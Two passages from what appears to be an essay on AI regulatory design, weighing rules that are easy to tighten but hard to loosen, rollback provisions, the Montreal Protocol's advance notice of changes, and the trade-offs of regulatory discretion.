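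A legislature can decide in advance which changes to a rule are easy. It could let a regulator tighten a rule when a published measure crosses a threshold, but require a vote to loosen it. If the regulator and the legislature both had to consent to weakening a rule, and each had an independent 10% chance of consenting in a given year, the chance of a weakening within ten years would be about 10%. It would be 65% if only one of them had to consent. In practice the same lobbyists would press both, so the protection would be smaller. Such a design also makes mistakes harder to undo, which matters if the first version of the rule was too strict. For this reason, Paz wants rules to include a way to roll them back.

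Publishing the formula would also help companies plan. The parties to the Montreal Protocol changed its schedules several times, but manufacturers knew the procedure and had about six months' notice of each binding change. Anthropic had no comparable warning of the June 2026 order against its models. Kolt and colleagues still see advantages in open-ended standards, because nobody can list every danger in advance. The discretion these standards give regulators is most useful for unfamiliar risks. But lobbying is hardest to detect when regulators have discretion, so a regulator who uses it should at least have to publish the evidence and reasons.
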